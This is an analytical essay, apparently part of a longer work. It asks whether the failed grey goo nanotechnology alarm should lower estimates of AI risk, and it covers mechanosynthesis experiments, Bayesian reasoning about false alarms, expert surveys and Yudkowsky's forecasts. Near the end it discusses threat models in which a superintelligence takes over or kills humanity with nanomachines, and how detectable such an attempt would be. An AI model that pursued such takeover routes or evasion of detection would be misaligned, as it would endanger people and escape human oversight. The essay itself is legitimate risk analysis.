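*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., May 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen positions on silicon. The researchers first exposed two reactive spots on a hydrogen-covered silicon surface. They removed a protective iodine atom from a molecule carrying a carbon pair, lined the molecule up with the spots and switched off the voltage. Then they repeatedly moved the silicon and the molecule together and apart, going 50 trillionths of a meter closer each time, until the carbon pair bonded to the silicon and stayed there. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They then arranged nine pairs in an X and joined pairs into chains of four atoms. A June paper from the same company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), describes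 adding carbon atoms to clean silicon and pulling silicon atoms out of it.

Smalley had expected this kind of pushing to produce the wrong reaction most of the time, but here it mostly produced the right one, with no enzyme and no liquid. His "very, very short list" has held up better. Cowie and colleagues note that on silicon without the prepared spots, the carbon pairs end up in a broad range of arrangements, so success depends heavily on preparing the site.

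The technique is still very far from producing a replicator. The microscope ran at four degrees above absolute zero, and each new transfer needed a fresh molecule. The largest structure for which the team gives success rates at every step contained eight carbon atoms, while a bacterium contains billions of atoms. Building that structure took four transfers, which worked between 84 and 97 percent of the time, so the chance of getting all eight atoms right was about 70 percent. Errors also accumulate, a problem that the National Research Council had stressed for complex products of any kind. At 93 percent per step, 100 placements would be free of errors roughly once in a thousand tries, unless somebody found and fixed the mistakes along the way.

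Work on molecular machines in water has gone much better. Protein design, which some biochemists had despaired of in 1986, is now an established technique. In DNA origami, researchers choose a DNA strand's sequence so that it folds into a planned shape. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, list boxes, gears and rotors among the results. A small batch can yield about a trillion copies, and a typical flat piece has around 200 places where a chemist can attach something else. They regard scaling up as a huge barrier, because building large things from tiny parts adds many more points of failure.

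People disagree about whether this counts as progress toward Drexler's goal. He did propose to start with proteins, so his first stage is going well. But DNA and proteins assemble themselves as they jostle about in water, and no machine puts them together piece by piece. Philip Ball makes this point in Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail*, about the motor that drives many swimming bacteria. The motor is about 26 nanometers across, spins several hundred times a second and looks remarkably like one of Drexler's drawings, yet it assembles itself in the chaos of the cell. Ball had written in a review of *Nanosystems* that Drexler was proposing to do the hard way what a little chemical ingenuity might do sooner. If he is right, each success with DNA and proteins shows that molecular machines are possible but also weakens the case for building an assembler.

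Drexler's defenders draw a more hopeful lesson from biology. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) bases its case on Drexler's argument from living cells, the long history of people using crude tools to make more precise ones, and the absence of any law of nature that forbids the goal. The engineer J. Storrs Hall, whose book the article discusses, thinks "a decade or two" of urgent work could bring unimaginable wealth. The article concedes that this reasoning has a limit. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but airplanes fly on different principles, and machines that flap like birds are far less capable. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), though enthusiastic, also describes the molecular factory as a long-term goal.

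Hall blames the delay partly on politics, which raises the possibility that the technology was prevented. The planners of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative at first described building large structures atom by atom. Once it was running, the program defined nanotechnology as control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, which included powders and coatings. According to Works in Progress, some people suspect that fear of grey goo scared officials away from the original goal. Others think that researchers who worked on powders and nanotubes wanted a share of the money.

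Jones agrees that American scientists treated Drexler unfairly, but he doubts that it made much difference. He thinks somebody in Europe or East Asia would have developed the technology if $1 billion a year for a decade could have produced it, as Hall is said to believe. That is a good answer to the claim that Washington stopped the technology, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody anywhere has made a serious attempt. The lack of a serious attempt, though, seems to be mostly due to scientific opinion. In the comments on Soft Machines, Jones wrote that few scientists asked for money to work on molecular nanotechnology because few thought it had the remotest chance of succeeding.

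Of the five explanations, difficulty has the most evidence. For free-roaming replicators, the lack of any good reason to build one probably matters nearly as much. There is little evidence that anyone prevented replicators from being built, and nobody has shown that they are impossible. The technology may still arrive late, but its first convincing steps place only a few carbon atoms at a time, so the delay would be longer than a few years.

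### A warning without a test

People who take AI risk seriously can reply that the grey goo warning was conditional. Harm might follow if people built a certain kind of machine, and nobody has built it yet, so the absence of harm doesn't make the warning a false alarm. Similarly, ten years of bicycle traffic wouldn't disprove an engineer's claim that a bridge will collapse under a 40-ton truck.

This reply is correct, but it shows only that experience has not refuted the warning about grey goo. It does not show that the warning came true, or that the engineer was right about the bridge.

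Skeptics reply that the people who raised the alarm made conditional warnings but also gave dates, such as Joy's 2020 and Kurzweil's 2025. When Jones spoke at a meeting of the Foresight Institute in 2005, the prevailing view there was that brisk engineering would soon produce the technology. His audience included dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defense world and an occasional congressman. These forecasts had made the warning urgent, and they failed. Without them, skeptics argue, a danger that may arrive in some unknown century is no reason to restrict research now.

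The charge that the alarm was false applies more to Joy than to Drexler, because Joy's version, the most famous one, proved wrong about timing, whereas Drexler's original version set no date. Ventura recalls that, in a 1991 book, Drexler and two coauthors answered the question of when molecular nanotechnology would arrive with "No one knows".

Skeptics also complain that if the absence of replicators in 2026 does not count against the warning, it is hard to see why their absence in 2056 should. We learn very little from a warning that can never fail, and anyone can produce one about any machine that does not exist. The complaint is fair when a conditional warning comes without supporting detail, but such a warning can include specific claims that others can check. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein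 took President Roosevelt more than an intuition about nuclear weapons. They had detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how the reaction would run away, and other physicists could check much of this before anyone had a bomb.

Parts of the grey goo warning can be checked in the same way. The Ottawa experiments partly answer whether a machine can build by placing molecules mechanically. Nobody has comparable evidence that a dry machine could feed on raw biomass, copy itself and outgrow bacteria, and the disaster would require all three.

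Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI in the early 2010s, says that something like grey goo, which people sometimes ridicule, "has happened at least twice on earth". His examples are the origin of life and the great oxygenation event, when microbes added large amounts of oxygen to the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. In both cases, self-copying things remade a planet without intelligence or a plan, so the examples count against dismissing the whole idea as absurd.

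Nielsen's two examples, the origin of life and the rise of oxygen-making microbes, are less helpful as a test of the actual warning. When life began, there was no living world for it to consume. The oxygen-making microbes poisoned many other organisms with a waste product over many millions of years, rather than turning them into copies of themselves. Drexler had imagined the biosphere reduced to dust in days. Since then, no bacterium has managed to eat everything else, though natural selection would have rewarded any that came close. Food, energy and competitors have always limited their growth. A grey goo replicator would have to escape those limits, which have held for every replicator so far, and Nielsen's examples give no reason to think that it could.

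They do not help with timing either. Nielsen adds that "we're not so far from being able to do it again", but he gives no date. His prediction therefore can't fail by missing one, as Joy's did, and a skeptic may fairly ask what would show that he was wrong.

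## How much one false alarm should change a probability

If the skeptics are right that grey goo was a false alarm, Bayes' rule offers a way to work out how far that should lower anyone's estimate of the danger from AI. The rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

### A worked example

Let D mean that a technology is really dangerous, and A that serious people have raised an alarm about it. The rule is:

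P(D | A) = P(A | D) × P(D) / [P(A | D) × P(D) + P(A | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the prior, the probability someone assigns to the danger before hearing any alarm. P(A | D) is the chance that a dangerous technology sets off an alarm, and P(A | not D) is the chance that a harmless one does. The probability of danger after an alarm equals the share of all alarms that come from dangerous technologies.

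All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the prior probability that a technology is dangerous is 10 percent, and a dangerous technology sets off an alarm 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that three of the ten technologies known to be harmless set off alarms. Because ten cases are a small sample, we can estimate the false alarm rate with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of alarms and two to the number of cases. This gives 4/12, or one in three, instead of 3/10.

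In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those set off alarms. The other 900 are harmless, but 300 of those set off alarms too. Of the 390 alarms, 90 are right, or about 23 percent. Although most of the alarms are false, hearing one should still more than double a person's estimate of the probability that a technology is dangerous, from 10 percent to about 23 percent.

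Adding grey goo as an eleventh harmless technology and a fourth false alarm raises the false alarm rate to 5/13 and lowers the belief from 23 percent to about 21 percent. Somebody who was worried at 23 percent would presumably still be worried at 21.

| Harmless technologies known (invented) | How many set off alarms | Estimated false alarm rate | Belief in danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
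| 10 | 3 | 4/12 | 23% |
| 11 | 4 | 5/13 | 21% |
| 20 | 13 | 14/22 | 14% |
| 20 | 3 | 4/22 | 35% |

The third row adds ten false alarms to the original record, and the skeptics' argument starts to have force. The last row adds ten harmless technologies that nobody feared. These make an alarm more informative, because they show that people don't panic about everything. Lists of past panics leave such cases out, but nobody can calculate a false alarm rate without them.

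There is also a limit to how far false alarms can lower the probability. If harmless technologies set off alarms just as often as dangerous ones, an alarm is no evidence of danger, and the probability returns to the prior of 10 percent. A skeptic who wants a lower figure has to argue for a lower prior. One more harmless technology might lower the prior to, say, 9.5 percent, which would bring the final probability down to about 20 percent. Someone whose prior comes from studying AI systems rather than from counting technologies has no reason to make even that adjustment.

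The example also assumes that we know grey goo was harmless, but the warning was conditional and has not been tested. Leaving the case out keeps the belief at 23 percent, and counting it as half a false alarm gives about 22. A skeptic could instead ask how often disaster follows a serious alarm within a fixed period, such as 25 years. Grey goo would then count in full, because no disaster followed. The question is reasonable, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to AI because it mixes technologies that proved safe with technologies that were never built.

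### The argument from coffee

How someone finds a case matters as much as the case itself. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, after reading a social media thread which argued that because people had once feared coffee and it had turned out to be safe, AI would be safe too. Alexander said that he constantly met arguments of this form, often from people he respected, and could not see why those people found them convincing.

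The coffee story shows that worried people can be wrong, but hardly anyone denies that. If the speaker means it to remind the listener of many other panics that came to nothing, someone has to show that such panics are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. If the story is meant as one piece of evidence among many, its value depends on how the speaker picked it. A case drawn at random from all past worries should change the listener's probability slightly, but one the speaker went looking for should change it almost not at all, because everyone already knew that at least one such case existed.

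Alexander admitted that his own side does something similar. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander conceded that this example shows little more than that a confident expert can be wrong about what is impossible.

Alexander's readers offered some better versions of the skeptics' argument. One compared alarms about technology to the old complaint that young people are getting worse. If every generation of elders says this in nearly the same words, the complaint probably reflects something about elders rather than the young. This is the most serious objection to Alexander, because an alarm that people would raise regardless of the danger is not evidence either way. But the objection requires evidence that the alarms are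 alike, and it can only return the probability of danger to what it was before the alarm.

Another reader suggested that people are relying on a rule of thumb about salesmen, that most threats described by someone who gains from your fear never materialize. The rule is sensible, and it explains why the argument so often comes with hints about the motives of people who warn about AI. How well it applies to a warning depends on whether the person giving it gains from the fear. Others thought that what people distrust is long-range prediction by experts, which has a bad record in general. If so, predictions that AI will be safe deserve the same distrust.

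Alexander's counterexamples also support his argument less than they seem to. Tobacco and leaded gasoline raise the prior probability that a technology is dangerous, because they add to the number of dangerous technologies. But insofar as people failed to worry about them in time, they also lower the estimated chance that a real danger sets off an alarm, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of danger.

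Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Kings disliked coffee houses because they expected people to plot revolution there, and people did. algon33's *The doomers were right* argues that many old warnings came true by the standards of those who gave them, although they got details wrong and overestimated the destruction. This is a fair point about warnings that a technology would change society, but it does not help with warnings of extinction, where overestimating the destruction is the whole mistake.

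### Which alarms belong together

Past alarms can be grouped into wider or narrower reference classes, and the choice of class largely determines how much one false alarm should change a probability. The widest class includes every panic about a new technology. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear grows, peaks and fades as the public gets used to the technology. Its examples include the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema. Pessimists Archive, a collection of newspaper clippings about past scares, draws on the same broad class. The investor Marc Andreessen has cited it against the alarm over AI, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng has wondered whether today's statements about human extinction will end up in it.

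A wide reference class supplies more examples, which one participant in *The technology bucket error*, an online dispute over whether AI is an exception to the rule that technology is good, argued make an estimate more likely to be correct. More examples do reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help if they are examples of something else. Some Victorian doctors, for instance, thought that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but nobody seems to have argued that trains would kill everyone, as some people now argue AI could.

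A class of all alarms must include the ones that proved right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar warning about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. A Canadian parliamentary committee asked Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about past fears. He agreed that many people who warned about technologies had been wrong, but added that nuclear weapons had turned out to be real, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

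Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases of health and environmental regulation that critics had called needless, then checked each against the scientific literature. Only four proved to be false alarms: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in expectation of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the evidence was too uncertain to say.

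The true share of false alarms could be higher than four in 88, because Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* counts a case only if a government had imposed measures and scientists later became highly confident that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was excluded because no government restricted the vaccine, though the claim is false. Grey goo would also be excluded, because no regulator banned replicators and nobody has shown that they would be harmless. The review does establish that people who compile lists of false alarms are often wrong about what belongs on them.

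A narrower class contains only predictions that technology would destroy civilization. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular fear of this kind before the First World War, not even during the Industrial Revolution, which counts against the idea that every new technology brings a panic. Such predictions became widespread after 1918. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said in the 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilization. People later feared worldwide nuclear fallout, mass starvation from overpopulation and a planet poisoned by industrial waste. Civilization survived, and the article concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply."

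This record is much better evidence for the skeptics than grey goo alone, because it is longer and the predicted outcomes are closer to extinction. Several of the predictions are still hard to judge. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization but right that bombers would devastate cities. Palladium attributes the decline of pollution to new equipment that governments made compulsory in the 1970s, so warnings about pollution may have helped to prevent the predicted harm. Nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, so much of what people feared about one is as untested as grey goo. Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern.

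The narrowest class contains warnings by the people who build the technology. They normally have strong reasons to play down its dangers, so a warning from them should be more informative. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) contrasts the AI companies' warnings with a classic moral panic, in which politicians and other authorities condemn something from outside. The paper interprets the warnings as marketing, since a product that could destroy civilization must be very powerful. If that is right, the makers of a harmless AI would also have a motive to raise the alarm, so warnings from AI companies would be weaker evidence of danger. Few if any earlier industries advertised this way, so there is little historical evidence to test this interpretation.

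Grey goo fits badly into this class, since nobody was building assemblers and the alarm did not come from working nanoscientists. If it did fit, it would change the probability more than it would in a large class. With no earlier harmless cases, Laplace's rule starts the false alarm rate at one half, and a first false alarm raises it to two thirds. In the invented example, that would lower the probability from about 17 percent to 13. A skeptic therefore has to put grey goo either in a large class, where it makes little difference, or in a small one, where it hardly belongs.

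### The missing dataset

Much of this is a factual question that somebody could research. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Marcel2 asked for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe, first in *Marcel2's quick takes* and then in a fuller post, *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*. The dataset would record whether people working on the technology shared the fear, and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time. Marcel2 thought it would be worth paying researchers up to $20,000 to finish it in about two months.

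A commenter on the fuller post named grey goo as the false panic most similar to the alarm about AI, but added that AI need not turn out the same way. Grey goo would get a mixed score on Marcel2's two questions, because few people in the field shared the fear but the claims partly survived scrutiny.

Nobody appears to have compiled a dataset of past alarms about technology and whether they proved right. The 88 regulatory cases come closest, but they mostly concern health and the environment, and the researchers chose them because somebody had already called them false alarms. Pessimists Archive collects clippings but does not score the claims in them. A useful dataset would also need to include technologies that frightened nobody, and the coders would have to judge old claims without being influenced by the outcomes, which would be difficult because they would already know many of them.

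### No survivors to keep the record

Even a perfect dataset would leave out any warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose the inhabitants of a hundred planets all heard the same warning. Whether it came true on one planet or on ninety, historians on the remaining planets would all report that every past warning of extinction had been false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in passing when he opened a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford in 2008. According to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, he announced the good news that no existential catastrophe had happened and then added, "Not one. Yet."

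*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes this gap as an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. The shadow doesn't hide a disaster that kills a third of humanity, because such a disaster leaves plenty of witnesses. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect to find some that killed a large fraction of the population, and none has. Beard and colleagues also discuss a proposal to study near misses, such as asteroids that passed close to Earth, which can reveal dangers that don't appear in the list of actual disasters. So skeptics can still learn something from history, though less than they could from an equally long record of failed warnings about smaller disasters.

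Marcel2 considered survivorship a minor flaw in the skeptics' argument. Survivorship hardly matters for grey goo, because the difficulty of the chemistry is enough to explain why we have seen no replicators.

### What the experts said in 2008

The Oxford conference also produced the best-known attempt to estimate the risks from nanotechnology and AI side by side. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, circulated an informal questionnaire among the participants between July 17 and 20. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports the median answers but not the number of respondents. Unlike later surveys of AI researchers, the questionnaire mostly reached specialists in other subjects, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and disease.

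| Event before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The participants considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to kill a million people. Skeptics can fairly point out that people who worried about AI in 2008 worried just as much about something that has since dropped out of the discussion. But the 5 percent estimate is for weapons, while grey goo was originally imagined as an accident, which the participants thought one tenth as likely to end humanity. Drexler and Phoenix had also ranked weapons above accidents four years earlier, and Phoenix spoke at the conference.

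Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected biases to have affected the rest. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post about the conference, Sandberg wrote that asking people for likelihoods invites them to confuse probability with concern. Beard and colleagues add that people at the same conference influence one another, so their errors may not cancel out.

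Later estimates for nanotechnology are far lower. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021, later updated) collects forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gives more weight to users with better track records. In June 2022 the forecasters gave nanotechnology a 0.06 percent chance of causing near extinction by 2100, defined as the loss of at least 95 percent of humanity within 25 years. By September 2023 their estimate had fallen to 0.01 percent, while their estimate for AI had risen from 1.56 to 3.39 percent.

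Another analysis, *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, used the site's unweighted forecasts and its author's own guesses. It estimated 0.245 percent for nanotechnology and 2.84 percent for AI, and compared these with the 2008 survey's 5 percent for each. The survey's figures would fall to 4.3 percent just because fewer years remained until 2100. Relative to that, the estimate for nanotechnology was 94 percent lower, the largest drop of any danger on the list, and the estimate for AI was 34 percent lower, the smallest.

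The gap between the two sets of forecasts shows how uncertain these probabilities are. In the unweighted version, the chance that nanotechnology would kill at least 95 percent of people was 0.42 percent, seven times the weighted figure for June 2022. Nobody can check such forecasts in time to learn from them, either. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is to predict the lowest possible risk of extinction, because nobody will be around to care if the prediction is wrong. Another replied that Metaculus points are a weak motive either way, because most forecasters will be dead by 2100.

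Events have not proved the 2008 figure wrong, since a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is compatible with nothing happening by 2026. The gap between that figure and the later ones shows that such estimates can differ by a factor of 20 or more depending on who is asked and when, even with no disaster or safety test to explain the difference. It does not show that the conference participants changed their minds, because the later figures come from different people. The AI figure in the 2008 survey came from the same participants answering in the same way, so it deserves no more trust than the one for nanotechnology.

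The survey also combined the chance that a technology arrives with the chance that it does great harm if it arrives. Anyone using nanotechnology as a precedent needs to keep these separate. The fall in the nanotechnology estimates probably reflects mostly a lower chance of arrival. On Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), which is still open, forecasters give only a 2 percent chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to nanotechnology, against 28 percent for AI. But if a nanotechnology catastrophe occurs, they give it a 48 percent chance of killing at least 95 percent of humanity, compared with 8 percent for a biological catastrophe.

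## The people and ideas the two alarms share

Several of the first people to worry about AI had earlier held great hopes and fears about nanotechnology. Some critics conclude that both alarms came from the same subculture and that AI is only its latest enthusiasm. Others single out individual forecasters and ask why anyone should believe them about AI when they were so wrong about nanotechnology.

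### One subculture

Adam Becker makes the fullest case against the subculture in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularize the worry about AI, and goes on to Bostrom, Kurzweil and others. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Yudkowsky looks forward to perfect health and immortality if people get AI right and expects extinction if they get it wrong. Karpf, in *Book Review*, praises Becker for documenting how these thinkers' work supports the technology billionaires and is supported by them. Becker calls the shared outlook "the ideology of technological salvation" and thinks fear of death lies behind it.

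Richard Jones saw the subculture at the Foresight Institute's 2005 meeting, which he recalls in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. He met Drexler, Ralph Merkle, J. Storrs Hall and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a cure for aging. People were friendly, but Jones felt uncomfortable in a "large congregation" whose beliefs he did not share. Its members expected Drexler's machines to end disease and scarcity, and intelligent machines to merge with humanity or surpass it. They saw the two technologies as closely connected. Nanobots, for example, would read the state of a person's brain so that a computer could run the mind. Jones traces blogs such as Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong back to this subculture. Their writers and readers formed the "rationalist" movement and began to explore how superhuman AI might go wrong.

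Other evidence supports Jones's account. *FAI FAQ draft*, written for a planned list of questions and answers about "friendly AI", explains what nanotechnology is. Drexler later worked on AI at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

The two alarms do share a history, but it explains the promises better than the warnings. Fear of death is a plausible reason to believe that a machine will make you immortal, but a much less obvious reason to believe that it will kill you and everyone you know. The hopes are old. A reviewer of *More Everything Forever* had a friend who first read about living long enough to live forever around 1940, when the friend was about eight. Farrell compares the enthusiasts to the alchemists who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone, but physicists can now turn other metals into gold, though at enormous expense.

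Becker also argues that language models cannot develop into a true general intelligence. If he is right, that is a strong reason to worry less, but his claim is about the technology, and the history is not evidence for it. Jones, who admires the book, thinks Becker may be too dismissive of these models.

The history affects how we should count opinions. If 50 people fear AI because they all read the same writer, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 50 independent judgments would be, and the writer's reliability matters more.

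### What Yudkowsky predicted

Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who raised both alarms. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, revisits an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about 20. In the essay, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He knew of a graph in which the smallest things people could manipulate reached the size of atoms by about 2035, but he thought recent news had made it out of date. That news included IBM's logo in xenon atoms and microscope probes that had just formed bonds between atoms. He believed that Drexler's ballpark figure was by then 2013.

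Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to end in disaster, more through weapons than grey goo. He wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of something powerful enough to destroy the planet. He thought civilization would keep changing until people either built a superintelligence or wiped themselves out, so he wanted the superintelligence to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its original purpose was to build advanced AI, and in 2001 Yudkowsky expected its system to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

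So fear of nanotechnology helped start the organized effort on AI risk, but Yudkowsky did not simply transfer that fear to AI. He had hoped that AI would save humanity from nanotechnology. Later he decided that his plans had neglected alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend, and that an unaligned superintelligence would be deadly. He gave up a project he had worked on for years. That is some evidence that arguments can change his mind, though he went from one prediction of doom to another.

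By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, since both times Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon cause human extinction. Garfinkel's other examples included a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team making the decisive breakthrough in AI with very little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of it.

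Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high, and pointed out that many other experts were very concerned.

### Whether a bad forecast should count

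Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and almost anyone would look bad in a list of their worst predictions. He later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about deference. He had collected the failures without taking into account that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had devised many of the early arguments.

Garfinkel stood by the nanotechnology example, however. A commenter had compared Yudkowsky's forecast to the dumb essays everyone writes in high school. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organization to deal with it and spend years working there. This seems right. Yudkowsky was seriously committed to the forecast, and its subject is closely related to AI risk, so his age makes it weaker evidence but not irrelevant.

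Yudkowsky had commented on the forecast himself six months before Garfinkel's post, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote an imaginary conversation about "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted a nanotechnology war before 2015 and AI that would transcend humanity in 2020. He accepted that somebody might find this prediction relevant and that it had been plainly wrong, but noted that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts. He also said he disliked people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better.

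That is a fair complaint about people who give up on forecasting, but it does not help answer Garfinkel's question of how far to trust Yudkowsky in particular. Garfinkel could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology mistake had taught him about predicting doom from AI. Yudkowsky had disowned his early work in general terms, but when he wrote about his mistakes, he mostly discussed why he had taken so long to see the danger in AI.

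The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. He thought that anyone who breaks new ground will get a lot wrong, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many people with cleaner records never made a big claim. Ngo thought the main reason to listen to pioneers is to learn which arguments deserve attention, and that listeners can correct for overconfidence. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but considered this separate from whether his probabilities were accurate. He added that pioneers may be too attached to their theories, and may even have been early because they were too confident.

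The probabilities affect funding decisions. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of work to prevent plagues that could end humanity. Preventing such a plague makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, but in more than half of cases if that figure is below 50 percent. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's numbers along with his arguments might abandon this work almost completely.

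The 1999 forecast is therefore a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates and near certainties. It is a much weaker reason to reject his arguments, because people can examine those without trusting him. Garfinkel says Yudkowsky has often asked them to do so. Only the forecast's date has been shown to be wrong, since the warning about misuse is as untested as the one about grey goo.

### Nanotechnology as a step in AI takeover

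Yudkowsky continued to think of nanotechnology as something an AI would invent. In the 2008 debate, he expected growth to be fastest once AI had developed it. In more recent writing, the "diamondoid bacteria" that Émile Torres ridiculed are his example of at least one way a superintelligence could kill everyone. The example is useful to him because an AI with such machines would no longer need people or their factories, and could attack before anyone knew there was a conflict.

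In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal found no scientific paper that used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which Yudkowsky seems to have coined in 2021. The closest real research was a collaboration led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their only experimental partner, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had begun as a critic of the idea. His team spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images and switched to silicon. In 2023 titotal guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. He made that estimate before the Ottawa experiments, which are still a long way from a factory.

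Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligent AIs could do it within a few years, not how fast human research moved. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about 5 percent for one made of diamond-like material, and he admitted that he had made up the first number. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong, and an automated laboratory that did all this would itself take years to build. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with a cooperative nation behind them might need only a year or two. Both had little evidence for their estimates, since neither superintelligent AI nor nanofactories exist.

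Kokotajlo also remarked that if nanotechnology took the AIs ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over. People who worry about AI usually say something similar when asked whether the scenario works without nanobots. Their main premise is that a superintelligence could outthink the people trying to stop it, which doesn't depend on any particular chemistry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, lists nanotechnology with bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that advanced AI might bring, and treats AI takeover as a separate challenge.

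This answer can seem too convenient, and readers debated it in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* using the analogy of a ship. Alice keeps insisting that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows her that the boilers are fine, she says that it will hit a sandbar instead. Alice could still be right, but her listeners should believe her a little less than before. Another reader objected that the real claim was that a saboteur was on board, and that the boilers were just one example of what he might attack. But if ten suggested methods of sabotage all turned out to be impossible, the passengers would surely relax somewhat, so ruling out one should reassure them at least slightly.

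How much a proof that nanotechnology is impossible would lower an estimate of AI risk depends on how much of the risk relied on nanotechnology. To use invented figures, suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks that in a fifth of those cases the AI could have succeeded only by using nanotechnology. The proof would lower the estimate to 8 percent.

Without nanomachines, it would be harder to argue that a single AI could kill everyone without warning. An AI that had to rely on people and ordinary industry would need more time and leave more traces. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping even an attempt to build nanomachines. Doubts about nanotechnology are therefore a better reason to question how sudden or certain a takeover would be than to rule one out.

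### Warnings from outside the subculture

Many people who warn about AI have no past in nanotechnology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and both now say that AI could lead to human extinction. Writers such as Bostrom had been making many of the same arguments for years, so Hinton's and Bengio's views are not entirely independent, but the two came to these arguments after decades of developing the technology. Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away, but said in 2023 that he no longer believed this. Garfinkel gives slightly more credit to people who first dismissed a pioneer's view and later moved toward it, since this suggests an open mind.

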